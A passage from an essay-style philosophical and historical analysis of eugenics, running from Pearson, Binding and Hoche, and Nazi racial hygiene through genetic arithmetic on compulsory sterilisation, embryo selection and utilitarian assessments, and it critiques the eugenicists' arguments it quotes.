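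Pearson supported these views with a theory that morality was a developed form of tribal habit, which had arisen because tribes whose members helped one another defeated tribes whose members did not. He held that morality therefore naturally weakened between people who were less closely related. He applied this theory to the European conquest of North America, admitting that the struggle had been terrible for Native Americans but judging that it had produced "a good far outbalancing its immediate evil".

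Even if Pearson was right about where sympathy came from, it would not follow that people should withhold it from outsiders, because explaining how a feeling spread does not establish who deserves it. He was also inconsistent about who was supposed to benefit. He urged the British to compete for Britain's benefit, but excused the suffering of the losers by appealing to the progress of mankind. If mankind's progress is what matters, a British patriot who became convinced that the Germans were the fitter people should have welcomed defeat. Pearson worried about German competition but did not draw this conclusion.

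### Binding and Hoche on "life unworthy of living"

In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920), two German professors, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, applied similar reasoning to killing. They asked whether some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. Binding, who wrote the legal half, contrasted a battlefield covered with dead young men with an asylum where staff cared devotedly for patients whose lives he considered "of negative value". He wanted the law to let relatives or guardians request the death of some incurable patients, but he ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live.

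Hoche, who wrote the medical half, argued that killing people he called "mentally dead" would not violate any claim to life, because they had no self-awareness and so could not make one. He had surveyed German institutions and put the cost of care at 1,300 marks a year for each of some 20,000 to 30,000 patients. He compared Germany after the war to a difficult expedition with no room for members at half strength. He wrote that the state was a whole with its own laws and rights, like a human body, which gives up parts that have become worthless or harmful. He also complained that nobody had seriously tried to stop "defective" people from reproducing.

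According to *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"* (Brody and Cooper, 2014), Binding and Hoche's book foreshadows Nazi thinking in some places and contradicts Nazi practice in others. Binding's rule about the will to live clearly contradicts that practice, because the regime's doctors murdered many patients who wanted to live. But even as written, the rule did little to protect patients whom doctors judged incapable of wanting anything, and Hoche claimed that doctors could identify these patients with complete certainty. His comparison with the body also gives no reason for such a rule, since a body part has no will for a surgeon to respect.

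### Racial hygiene and the body of the people

The physician Alfred Ploetz coined the term "racial hygiene" in 1895, and German eugenicists soon adopted it. They were already discussing cost before the First World War. According to *Human dignity in the Nazi era*, the number of people in Prussian asylums rose by 429 per cent between 1885 and 1900, while the population grew by 48 per cent. In 1911 a science journal offered a cash prize for the best essay on what "bad racial elements" cost the state and society.

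The geneticist Fritz Lenz made the race the standard of value, which left no independent ethical basis for objection. He set out this view in an essay on the renewal of ethics, which Jungcurt (2023) dates to 1917. He republished it in 1933, when the new government was writing its sterilisation law, under a title that means "Race as a Principle of Value". Not everyone who wrote about racial hygiene put the race first. Goldstein (1913) argued that the wish to improve the race was itself ethical, because it came from concern for other people. Goldstein concluded that racial hygienists could learn from animal breeders, but could apply those lessons to human beings only as far as ethics allowed.

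In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler described the state as a means of preserving the race. He rejected both the idea that the state's authority is an end in itself and the more liberal idea that the state exists partly for its subjects' welfare. His doctrine therefore ranked the race above both the state and the individual, whereas Pearson had wanted better breeding to strengthen the nation.

German doctors could accept this and still use the language of medical ethics. *Six Values Never to Silence* describes how they transferred the duty to do good from the patient to the *Volk*, the people as a whole. In 1942 Rudolf Ramm, a doctor who made medical policy for the Nazi party, published a handbook on the duties of the profession. According to *The Medical Professional Elimination Program*, German doctors had great respect for the Hippocratic oath, and Ramm's book gave future doctors a moral justification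 for what the regime asked of them. A doctor who sees the people as his patient can sterilise a healthy woman and believe that he is treating someone. The same priority went far beyond reproduction. *The Holocaust, medicine and becoming a physician* counts five Nazi programmes that put the "health" of the people above that of individuals, from the removal of Jewish doctors to genocide.

### The shared argument and the utilitarian alternative

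These writers disagreed about a great deal, including whether anyone should be killed, but much of their reasoning fits one pattern:

1. The race, nation or people has a value of its own, which outranks that of its members.
2. Individuals matter as parts of it, according to what they add.
3. Some individuals, or the children they would have, weaken it.
4. The state, acting for the whole, may therefore remove them or prevent them from having children.

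Utilitarians value only the well-being of individuals, so this reasoning is not utilitarian, although people often call it that because it sacrifices some people for a greater good. If a cheerful man with Down syndrome will never earn his own living, a utilitarian still gives his happiness as much weight as the same amount of happiness in an engineer. Pearson would give it weight only if neglecting the man damaged national solidarity. A utilitarian might still sacrifice the man's interests, but only for larger gains in other people's well-being, so a stronger race would justify the sacrifice only if it led to such gains.

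In 1883, Galton argued that people who regretted the gradual extinction of an "inferior" race were confusing the race with its individual members. If members of the "superior" race simply married earlier and found work more easily, he claimed, there would be no more unhappiness overall than if the other race had won, but the world would be "permanently enriched". A utilitarian who accepted his claim about unhappiness would still ask whether the winners would be happier than the losers would have been. Galton's argument depends on treating the "superior" type as valuable in itself.

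### Perfectionism

Perfectionists believe that human excellence is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. They do not have to value races or states for their own sake, because excellence can belong entirely to individual lives. But some perfectionists have ranked those lives, with results almost as harsh as Pearson's.

Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and theologian, held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and that knowledge and virtue are higher goods than pleasure. In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907) he accepted a kind of equality in which one person's good counts as much as the *like* good of anyone else. This allows great inequality, because only like goods count equally, so people who can achieve higher goods count for more. Rashdall thought that the well-being, and perhaps even the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people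 might have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life.

In an 1874 essay on Schopenhauer, Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that humanity's task was to produce rare, great individuals, and that other people gave their own lives the highest value by living for them. He did not base this ranking on adding up the good in different lives. Stanley Cavell and some other philosophers read the essay as advice to pursue one's own higher self. That reading is harder to apply to *Twilight of the Idols*, written in 1888, in which Nietzsche wanted doctors to suppress "degenerating" life and to help decide who had the right to reproduce.

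Suppose that ten people could each reach an excellence of 50, or that one could reach 100 if the other nine served him and stayed at 10. The second arrangement is better if only the highest excellence matters, but the first is better if each person's excellence counts, because its total is 500 instead of 190. Rashdall also added up the good in different lives, so his conclusion depended on a belief, for which he gave no good evidence, that white people's lives could be vastly more valuable than other people's.

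A perfectionist who values everyone's excellence has several reasons to doubt that breeding is the way to promote it. Excellence lies in what people do with their abilities, so a gifted child has only the potential for it. Teaching existing people improves their own lives, unlike replacing their children with other people's. People can also achieve excellence in raising children, and sterilisation takes away that chance. Still, a perfectionist who adds up excellence across future generations has some reason to want more gifted children. Perfectionism alone does not rule out compulsion, but it does treat what an "unfit" person could achieve as a reason against compulsion.

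### Can a nation have interests of its own?

It makes sense to say that a group has interests. A nation can owe debts that no living citizen incurred, and an orchestra can improve over a century in which every player is replaced. Many people would regret losing a language even if its last speakers had happily switched to another. These examples suggest that the good of a group is not simply the good of its current members.

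These doctrines do not show that a group can be well or badly off in the way a person can. Herbert Spencer, who did much to popularise the comparison between societies and organisms, recognised that an animal is conscious as a whole and its separate cells are not, whereas in a society only the members are conscious. He concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members. Hoche's argument from the body ignores this difference. Losing a finger can be good for a patient because the patient goes on living, but a state that gets rid of its patients has no experiences that could improve.

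Much of the appeal of "the good of the race" probably comes from concern for future people. That concern is serious, but it does not show that the race has value apart from its members, since one can care about future people as individuals. Even if a people or a culture does have value of its own, its defenders still have to explain why that value outweighs a living woman's claim to her own body.

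### Fitness, worth and the choice of an ideal

In biology, fitness is roughly an organism's success in leaving offspring. Pearson complained that the "feckless and improvident" had the largest families in Britain, which by the biological standard made them the fittest people in the country. By "fit" he clearly meant more capable and more useful to the nation. Those may be reasonable qualities to value, but natural selection does not establish that they are. Eugenicists who feared that the unfit were outbreeding the fit were no longer using the biological measure of fitness.

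Pearson's kind of fitness is also partly competitive. Miyasaki (2021), in *A Nietzschean critique of liberal eugenics*, tests for such values by asking whether an improvement would lose its point if all parents improved their children equally. He uses the test to criticise parents who want their children to outdo others, but it also applies to nations. If every country bred equally able soldiers and engineers, none would gain an advantage in Pearson's struggle, though selection would have harmed people in all of them.

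Someone also has to decide what counts as better. Galton appealed to what nearly everyone except "cranks" would choose, Pearson to statesmen who had learned from science, and Hoche to doctors. Each gave great authority to people much like himself, while the people whose children were at stake had almost no say.

### Was the error a single ranking of traits?

Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, argues that the root of eugenics was a principle he calls the Eugenical Maxim, rather than coercion. He supports giving parents access to genetic technology and asks what would stop them or their governments from repeating the old abuses. The maxim holds that some traits are good for a child to be born with and others bad, that these traits matter enormously because there will be so many children, and that "we" should therefore use the available tools to spread the good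 ones. Eugenicists disagreed about which traits were good and who "we" were, but he thinks they all accepted some version of the maxim.

If he is right, removing force would not fix the underlying problem. He imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. Nobody has to accept the money, and the policy prevents no births, but it is still wrong. He also points out that when genetics showed that sterilisation would barely change the gene pool, some eugenicists continued to defend it as a way to spare society the burden of caring for the children.

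The obvious reply is that some traits really are bad. Anomaly mentions psychopathy and Tay-Sachs disease. Tay-Sachs is very hard to dispute, since its usual form kills children within a few years. Miyasaki challenges the idea of objectively good traits, arguing that an ability has value only if its owner has the power to use it, and that a disability can strengthen a person's other abilities. That is plausible for some deaf people, who value their language and community, but a child with Tay-Sachs has no compensating ability to develop.

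Benson-Tilsen concedes that some traits are objectively good or bad. He says that deafness is of course bad for a child, though there is something good about it too. But he denies that such judgements entitle a collective to impose them. He observes that there are also good and bad things to say, but that this doesn't justify a Ministry of Truth. He would leave nearly all genetic choices to parents and allow the state a say only in extreme cases.

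If some traits are indeed worse than others, the error must lie in what eugenicists added to that belief. They extended a short list of terrible diseases into a ranking that covered intelligence, thrift and sexual conduct, and they treated people who ranked low as worth less as people. They also gave the state authority to act on the ranking. Someone can want fewer children to suffer from Tay-Sachs without taking any of these steps.

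Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis also doesn't fit every case. For instance, the Swedish rule about people thought unable to bring up children required no view about inherited traits. Even if coercion was not the root of eugenics, it caused most of the harm. If the German government had ranked its citizens in the same way but made every operation voluntary, it would still have insulted hundreds of thousands of people, but most of them could have gone on to have children.

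## Could compulsory selection achieve its aims?

A case for compulsion needs claims about inheritance, effect and necessity. Whether a government could establish them depends mostly on the trait. Preventing births works quickly against some single-gene diseases and extremely slowly against others. For traits such as intelligence, which many genes influence, the result depends on how many people the state is willing to stop from having children.

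### Recessive conditions

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A condition is recessive if only people with two faulty copies have it. Someone with one faulty copy, called a carrier, is healthy but has a 50% chance of passing that copy to each child.

Let q be the share of all copies of the gene in the population that are faulty. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child has two faulty copies with probability q² and is a carrier with probability 2q(1 − q). Now suppose that the state stops every affected person from having children, and that everyone else has equally large families on average. The next generation's parents are then the carriers and the people with two normal copies. Half of the carriers' copies are faulty, so the share of faulty copies among the parents is

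q(1 − q) / [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)] = q / (1 + q)

This means that 1/q goes up by exactly 1 in each generation. Starting from a frequency of q₀, the frequency after n generations is

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n q₀)

If 1 birth in 10,000 is affected, q₀ is 0.01. Among 10,000 people, one affected person has two faulty copies and about 198 carriers have one each. The policy therefore misses the 99 per cent of faulty copies that are in carriers. Halving the number of people affected means halving q², so 1 + 0.01n has to reach the square root of 2, or about 1.41. That takes about 41 generations, or more than a thousand years.

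| Affected births at the start | q₀ | Fall in affected births after one generation | Generations needed to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 17.4% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | 6.0% | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 41 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.9% | 93 |

Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the policy. They include perfect enforcement, no new mutations, and affected people who would otherwise have had as many children as anyone else, which is often false for serious conditions. The bottom row matches the British frequency of phenylketonuria, a disorder of body chemistry that causes severe intellectual disability if untreated. In *Phenylketonuria*, his inaugural lecture as professor of eugenics at University College London, the geneticist Lionel Penrose (1946) noted that among more than 500 reported cases, only three families were known to have had any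 offspring. Sterilising the patients would therefore have prevented almost no new cases.

The alternative is to sterilise the carriers. Penrose calculated that this would affect about 1 per cent of the normal population of Britain, if anyone could identify them, and said that "only a lunatic" would propose it. He also thought that about two people in three carried at least one serious recessive defect, so a state that applied the policy to all such conditions would have to sterilise most of its citizens.

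A ban on marriage between first cousins would do more, because cousins often carry the same faulty copy of a gene. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that it would cut one form of inherited deafness by about 25 per cent and a fatal skin disease by nearly 50 per cent. He remarked in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) that the only body in Britain advocating this kind of eugenics was the Catholic Church, which opposed the other kinds. A marriage ban is also coercive, but it leaves both cousins free to have children with other people.

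### Dominant conditions, late onset and new mutations

One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause a dominant condition. If everyone with that copy shows symptoms early in life, the state can find them all, and preventing them from having children would end the inherited cases in one generation. New mutations would still cause some cases. Haldane pointed out that mutations account for a larger share of cases when a disease kills people young or makes them less fertile, because few of those affected pass it on. Compulsion would therefore prevent the smallest share of cases in the most serious dominant diseases.

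Late onset is another obstacle. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder caused by a dominant gene, usually appears in middle age, after most patients who want children have had them. The German law of 1933 covered it, but a doctor who waited for symptoms would generally have acted too late. Haldane found the same problem with schizophrenia, which does not follow a simple dominant pattern. About 8 to 10 per cent of patients' children developed it, but only 30 per cent of those children were born after the parent's first admission to hospital. He concluded that sterilising every schizophrenic in Germany would reduce the number in the next generation by no more than about 3 per cent. To prevent one case, the state would have to sterilise about sixteen patients and prevent the births of ten normal children.

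To prevent late-onset diseases, a state would have to act against people who are still healthy. A genetic test for Huntington's disease has existed since 1993, so a government could now prevent nearly all inherited cases within a generation or so. But the same technology can test embryos before pregnancy, which lets people at risk have children without the gene, so the state would have no need to stop them from becoming parents.

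Haemophilia raises a similar problem, because healthy women pass it to their sons. In one family that Haldane examined, sterilising a woman after her first haemophiliac son was born would have prevented the births of three haemophiliacs and six normal children. He asked whether officials would have applied such a law to Queen Victoria, who was a carrier.

### Punnett, Fisher and the value of slow progress

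In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett applied the arithmetic of recessive genes to "feeblemindedness", which he and most geneticists of the time took to be a single recessive condition. He calculated that if 1 person in 100 had it, it would take 22 generations to reduce that to 1 in 1,000, another 68 to reach 1 in 10,000 and another 216 to reach 1 in 100,000. The formula above gives the same numbers. He put the starting figure for the United States at 3 per 1,000 and wrote that reaching 1 in 100,000 there would need over 250 generations, "or about 8000 years".

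Opponents of sterilisation seized on these figures, although Punnett was himself a eugenicist. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that he concluded eugenicists would have to identify the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

The statistician Ronald Fisher answered Punnett in 1924. Using Punnett's own assumptions, he calculated that the policy would reduce feeblemindedness by 17.4 per cent in the first generation and by more than 40 per cent after three. He then challenged those assumptions. He thought that feeblemindedness had many genetic causes, and that feebleminded people tended to have children with one another. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) explain in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that this pattern of mating would make selection work faster than Punnett had calculated. Barker (1989), in *The Biology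 of Stupidity*, quotes Fisher's hope of leaving the next generation "a substantial eugenic legacy".

Fisher was right that Punnett had used a misleading measure. Nobody rejects a vaccine because it would take thousands of years to eliminate a disease completely, and an intervention that prevented one case in six within thirty years would be a considerable success. Anyone who thinks the policy's aim is good and its means acceptable should count slow gains in its favour.

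But the figure of 17 per cent depends on a single recessive gene that affects 1 person in 100. A simpler check, which needs no theory of the genes involved, is to find the share of affected births that have an affected parent, because sterilising affected people can prevent only those births in one generation. On Punnett's assumptions, the share would be about 19 per cent. Aylward and McGuire (2025) recount in *Defective data* that Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist with long experience of such patients and their families, put the real share at about 5 per cent and called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". Haldane later estimated a reduction of about 10 per cent, while noting that other estimates ran from 5 to 30. These estimates come from real families and already reflect who had children with whom, so Fisher's point about mating is no reason to raise them.

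Haldane also described a Birmingham survey of 345 schoolchildren with at least one parent who had attended a special school for "mental defectives". Only 25 of the children were at such a school or due to be examined for one. Sterilising the parents would have prevented those 25 births and 320 others. Most of the 320 were normal, and a few went on to secondary school.

The Eugenics Society, which was campaigning for a law on voluntary sterilisation, distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president asked Fisher for a longer version that would be "rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. By the end of 1930 the society had dropped the figure. Its general secretary, C. P. Blacker, reported that Fisher had meant it only as an academic correction to Punnett. Blacker also said he could not find out what reduction Fisher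 thought possible in practice.

The historian Diane Paul and the geneticist Hamish Spencer rejected the common later criticism that eugenicists had made an elementary mistake by overlooking the carriers. They found that geneticists who supported eugenics generally knew the arithmetic, but thought that slow progress was still worthwhile or that carriers should be targeted too. Barker gives the example of the American zoologist A. F. Shull, who in 1938 wanted officials to investigate the family histories of would-be immigrants before they sailed. Blacker accepted that sterilising only "mental defectives" would achieve little, and wanted to include people somewhat below average intelligence. The arithmetic alone is therefore not enough to refute eugenics, because someone who considers the aim urgent can respond to a weak policy by demanding a wider one.

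### Traits that many genes influence

Fisher's suspicion that intellectual disability had many causes turned out to be correct, and ordinary differences in intelligence involve a very large number of genes. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater argued in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* that traits of this kind mattered far more for practical eugenics than single-gene conditions did. Animal breeders predict how quickly such traits will change with a short equation:

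response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference in a trait's average between the people who become parents and the whole population. The response is the change in that average in the next generation. Heritability here means the share of the trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of individual genes, because parents do not reliably pass on effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

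Suppose that the lowest 2 per cent of people on some trait have no children. If the trait follows a bell curve, the average of the remaining 98 per cent is about 0.05 standard deviations above the old average. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average rises by about 0.025 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on an IQ scale. A person's scores often differ by more than this when they take an IQ test twice. The share of children below the old cut-off would fall from 2 per cent to between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent. That is a reduction of roughly 6 to 9 per cent, close to what Tredgold and Haldane estimated from actual families.

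This calculation assumes perfect enforcement, equal average family sizes among everyone else, and an unchanged environment. It also assumes that the lowest 2 per cent would otherwise have had as many children as other people. But Haldane noted that people with the most severe disabilities had few children, so the real effect would probably be smaller. If the state continued the policy for ten generations, or about three centuries, the average might rise by 4 points.

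None of this rules out changing a human population through selection. Collins, in *Eugenics and regression to the mean*, points out that breeders have transformed farm animals and dogs. If a government barred everyone with below-average intelligence from having children, parents would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean, and average IQ would rise by about 6 points in one generation. But such a policy would forbid half the population to have children. Even Nazi Germany, which ran the largest eugenic sterilisation programme, sterilised less than 1 per cent of its population.

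### Heritability and the environment

Some eugenicists accepted that selection was slow but thought nothing else could work. In a 1905 textbook that Aylward and colleagues quote, Punnett wrote that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea". He meant that schooling helps the people who receive it but not their offspring, so permanent progress has to come from breeding.

Punnett was right that teaching parents does not alter the genes they pass on. But each generation can send its own children to school, and the benefit lasts as long as people keep the schools open. This is true even if heritability is high, because heritability describes differences between people in one population in their current environments, and does not measure what would happen if the environment changed for everyone.

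*Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* gives the heritability of height, based on twin studies, as roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Yet average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the twentieth century, as children ate better and had fewer serious infections. Average IQ scores in many industrial countries rose by about three points a decade for much of that century. Psychologists disagree about what those gains measure, but genetic change could not have produced them so quickly. At that rate, scores rose in less than two years by the 0.4 points that selection against the lowest 2 per cent would take a generation to produce.

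Phenylketonuria shows the same thing for a single gene. Among children on an ordinary diet, genes alone determine who develops the condition. Penrose nevertheless insisted in 1946 that an inborn condition might be treatable, and noted that a protein-free diet temporarily stopped patients from excreting the abnormal acid. In the 1950s doctors developed a diet low in phenylalanine, the component of protein that these patients cannot process. Babies who start the diet soon after birth now usually grow up with normal intelligence, though the gene is no rarer than before.

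Penrose also warned that estimates of heritability can be too high, because siblings share a home as well as genes. He concluded that a slight improvement in the environment during one generation "could easily swamp" any effect of differences in fertility. Breeders need to know a trait's heritability to predict how fast selection will work, but a government also has to compare selection with better schools, food and medicine, and it cannot tell from heritability which would do more.

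### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can now have a laboratory test several embryos and choose which one to implant. These tests work well for many single-gene diseases. For traits that many genes influence, laboratories calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants.

Recent studies find that polygenic scores offer limited help in choosing an embryo. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* tested a breast cancer score on 184 sisters, some of whom had had the disease, and then applied it to 1,722 embryos from 310 treatment cycles. Comparing sisters is a demanding test, and a relevant one because parents choose between sibling embryos. The score's performance was modest. How much the embryos differed in predicted risk depended largely on how many there were and on the parents' own genetic risk.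 The review *Prenatal genomics and autism* also describes the expected gains from polygenic selection as modest, and it found no validated threshold at which a prenatal autism score would justify any clinical action.

A rough calculation shows how modest the gain from selection might be. Suppose a score accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in a trait across the population. Only about half of the variation in the score occurs within families, because siblings differ less than strangers do. If parents have five embryos and choose the one with the highest score, the expected gain over a random choice is about 0.26 standard deviations, or 4 points on an IQ scale. This assumes that any of the embryos could lead to a birth and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, though it often predicts them less well. The gain is also an average, and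 many parents would choose an embryo that did worse than another would have done.

Accuracy also varies with ancestry, because most of the people in the underlying studies have European ancestors. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* cites earlier work on 17 traits, in which scores developed on Europeans were about 37 per cent less accurate for people of South Asian ancestry, 50 per cent less for East Asians and 78 per cent less for Africans. In the example above, a 78 per cent loss of accuracy would cut the expected gain from 4 points to about 2. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* finds that the loss is greater for highly heritable traits that depend on very many genes, such as height, than for traits such as cholesterol. A state that imposed one score on a mixed population would make more mistakes about embryos from some groups than from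 others.

Better data will probably narrow these gaps and improve the scores. Even so, a compulsory programme would have to make couples who could conceive naturally go through in vitro fertilisation, which requires hormone treatment and a procedure to collect the woman's eggs. A voluntary programme would give the same expected gain to each couple who wanted it.

### From feasibility to permission

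The weakest part of the case for compulsion is the claim that it is necessary. Couples can learn whether they both carry a recessive disease, and they can test embryos for a dominant one. Some might still refuse, so only compulsion would prevent every case, but a government would then have to justify the force by the few cases that voluntary testing missed.

Whether compulsory selection works also depends on its aim. Sterilising everyone with a rare recessive disease would barely change the population's genes, but it would succeed at once if the aim were to stop particular people from becoming parents, as it partly was in Sweden.

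Huntington's disease is the strongest factual case for compulsory selection. The gene is dominant, the test is accurate, the disease is terrible, and a policy that everyone obeyed would nearly eliminate it. But a healthy woman of twenty-five who has the gene and wants to conceive naturally could still object that the state has no right to stop her, however well the policy works.

The geneticist Haldane listed six ways of dealing with a dominant disease, from discouraging marriage to compulsory sterilisation. He said that choosing among them meant weighing goods such as health and liberty, which was not a question for the biologist. He called compulsory sterilisation "a piece of crude Americanism". He noted that the operation would kill a small proportion of the women who had it, and suspected that the sanctity of life might matter more to the state in the long run than having fewer "defectives".

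## Could a utilitarian support compulsory selection?

A utilitarian could support compulsory selection, though the requirements are hard to meet. Utilitarians value rights because respecting them usually makes people better off. If an inherited condition causes great suffering, and preventing it reduces well-being less than the condition would, a utilitarian would not reject compulsion merely because it violates a right. Most people already accept similar reasoning when governments quarantine travellers without their consent or make parents send their children to school, because the benefits are large and the burdens bearable.

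Compulsory selection is probably easiest for a utilitarian to support when everybody still becomes a parent. Suppose a couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, so about a quarter of their embryos will have it. A laboratory could test the embryos cheaply, but the couple would rather leave the outcome to chance. If the law requires the test, they will have a different child, who will almost certainly be free of the disease. The couple's preference for chance cannot outweigh a small child's slow death, so a utilitarian who opposes this law has to appeal to its side effects.

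Some bioethicists have proposed something close to compulsory selection. First Things' *Reproductive Coercion and the New Eugenics*, a hostile account, reports that Janet Malek and Judith Daar want the law to give parents who use IVF a duty to maximise their future children's well-being "by all reasonable means". They argue that this would make the children better off, give them more self-determination and reduce inequality. But a duty to maximise well-being would require far more than avoiding Tay-Sachs, and it would apply only to people who have already accepted the burdens of IVF. Requiring everyone to use IVF would be much harder to defend because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is very expensive and often fails.

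### Ten thousand sterilisations

Sterilisation does much worse than embryo testing on most utilitarian views. Suppose a government sterilises 10,000 people who would each have had two children, each with a 5 per cent risk of a severe inherited condition. The policy prevents the births of about 1,000 children with the condition and 19,000 without it.

The numbers in this example are invented. An ordinary person has a lifetime well-being of 80, and a life at 0 is no better or worse than never existing. The condition might leave people at 30, which is well below average but still worth living, or at −40, which is worse than never existing. Ten million people, including the 10,000, exist whether or not the births are prevented, and each has 80. The table shows the effect of preventing the births, before counting the effects of sterilisation on anyone else.

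| View | If affected lives score 30 | If affected lives score −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −1,550,000 | −1,480,000 |
| Average | +0.005 | +0.012 |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0 |
| Person-affecting, except that miserable lives count | 0 | +40,000 |

On the total view, the policy is very bad because it prevents 19,000 good lives, worth 1,520,000 units in total. Sterilisation would break even only if each affected life were 19 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. The awkward implication is that, if good lives that never happen count so heavily, a government also has a reason to press people into having more children than they want.

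Under average utilitarianism, preventing the births of the 19,000 makes no difference, because they would have been as well off as everyone else. The other 1,000 would have lowered the average slightly, so preventing their births raises it, even if they would have been glad to be alive.

Whether any of the 20,000 children will exist depends on the policy, so on a strict person-affecting view none of them counts. That seems wrong for a child whose life would be nothing but pain. Many philosophers who like the view therefore add an asymmetry, on which the misery of a life is a reason not to create it but the happiness of a life is no reason to create it. This gives sterilisation more support, because the miserable lives now count against creating the children while the 19,000 good lives still don't count in favour.

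The calculation so far leaves out the harm to the 10,000 people sterilised. *Creating Human Beings*, a chapter on the ethics of procreation, describes control over whether and how to have children as immensely important to almost everyone. If forced sterilisation makes each person 10 points worse off, the total loss is 100,000. That is more than the 40,000 gained on the amended person-affecting view, and on the strict version there is no gain. The loss lowers the average by 0.010, which is more than the gain in the average if affected lives are worth living and slightly less if they are not.

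Only the average view still favours the policy, and only if the condition makes life worse than nothing. Even then, ordinary diagnostic error is enough to reverse the result. If doctors had misdiagnosed a fifth of the 10,000, and those people carried no special risk, the policy would prevent 800 affected births instead of 1,000, and the gain in the average would no longer outweigh the loss.

If a million other people feared they might be next and lost a tenth of a point each, their fear would add as much harm as the operations. Families and taxpayers would save the cost of caring for 1,000 people, but they would also lose the work, taxes and company of 19,000 others. Officials might then extend the list of conditions, as Swedish and Japanese lawmakers did. In *Ethics, eugenics, and politics* (2014), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that schemes of genetic improvement look harmless only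 under very optimistic assumptions about politics, and that in practice they would probably lead back to something like the old eugenics.

Now suppose the same 10,000 people use embryo testing and have 20,000 unaffected children. Compared with doing nothing, total well-being rises by 50,000 or 120,000, depending on how bad the condition is, minus the burdens of IVF. Nobody loses the chance to be a parent. A utilitarian who wants fewer people to suffer from the condition should therefore start with testing and ask whether compulsion would add anything to an offer of free tests.

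Huntington's disease is the strongest case for compulsion on genetic grounds, but it looks weaker on utilitarian ones. Most people with the gene have decades of good health before symptoms begin, so their lives are very likely worth living. On the total view, stopping a carrier from having any children makes the world worse.

### What disabled and sterilised people report

Few conditions would fit the figure of −40, judging by what disabled people say about their lives. Dickinson and colleagues (2007) surveyed European children aged eight to twelve with cerebral palsy, and the 500 who could answer for themselves rated their quality of life about as highly as other children did. Skotko and colleagues (2011) surveyed 284 Americans with Down syndrome, and nearly 99 per cent said they were happy with their lives.

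Both surveys probably overstate wellbeing somewhat. Another 318 children in the European sample had intellectual disabilities too severe for them to answer, and the American researchers recruited through Down syndrome organisations, which may attract families who are coping well. Becoming disabled in adulthood also seems to do lasting harm. Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after the onset of a long-term disability and found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction, with little recovery. But these people had lost abilities and plans, unlike someone born with a condition.

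People often badly misjudge the quality of life with a disability they don't have. When Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury, only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people with such an injury said they were. Doctors were prone to the same error when they sat on the German courts and American boards that decided who should be prevented from having children. The finding doesn't show that disability is never bad for people, and it doesn't apply to Tay-Sachs, but it suggests that a state relying on the impressions of healthy professionals would greatly overstate the benefits of compulsory selection.

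The evidence on regret is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In a large American study of women who had chosen to be sterilised, Hillis and colleagues (1999) estimated that about 13 per cent would express regret within fourteen years, and 20 per cent of those aged thirty or under when sterilised. These women had wanted the operation, so people who did not want it presumably regret it more often. In California, Gosney and Popenoe reported in 1929 that most of the sterilised patients they had heard from were satisfied, but both men were campaigning for the policy. Sabagh and Edgerton (1962) interviewed former patients of a California institution and found that about two-thirds disapproved of their sterilisation. Many saw it as a mark of low status that they had to hide from spouses and neighbours.

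### Procreative beneficence

Philosophers who think that parents ought to select their children mostly reject compulsion. The best-known principle of selection is Julian Savulescu's procreative beneficence. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009), Savulescu and Guy Kahane argue that a couple who are going to have a child anyway have a significant moral reason to pick the possible child likely to have the most well-being. Because the principle compares possible children, it supports waiting two months to conceive if the later child is likely to have a better life, but it gives no one a reason to have more children or to have none.

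Savulescu and Kahane do not think this reason always outweighs others. In *Understanding procreative beneficence* (2016), they compare its strength to that of the advice that parents should give their child the best education. Most people agree with that advice but don't expect parents to ruin themselves or neglect their other children to follow it.

The British philosopher John Harris reaches a similar view through different reasoning. He says that a person is in a "harmed condition" if they have a disadvantage it would be rational to prefer not to have, even if they could not have existed without it. His example is a daughter whose genes gave her a hand with no little finger. In his view, parents have moral reasons to avoid such disadvantages and to choose improvements, but they do not wrong a child whose life is worth living.

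Savulescu and Harris leave the decision to parents partly because they rely on Mill's principle that the state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. Because of the non-identity problem, a child with a worthwhile life has no complaint that her parents selected her or failed to select someone else, so on this view the parents have harmed nobody. Savulescu and Harris also give great weight to people's interest in making their own reproductive decisions. Savulescu adds that no one knows for certain which lives are best, and that society finds out by letting couples act on their own judgement. He even defends the right of deaf parents to choose a deaf child, although he thinks they would be making a mistake.

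### Sparrow's argument

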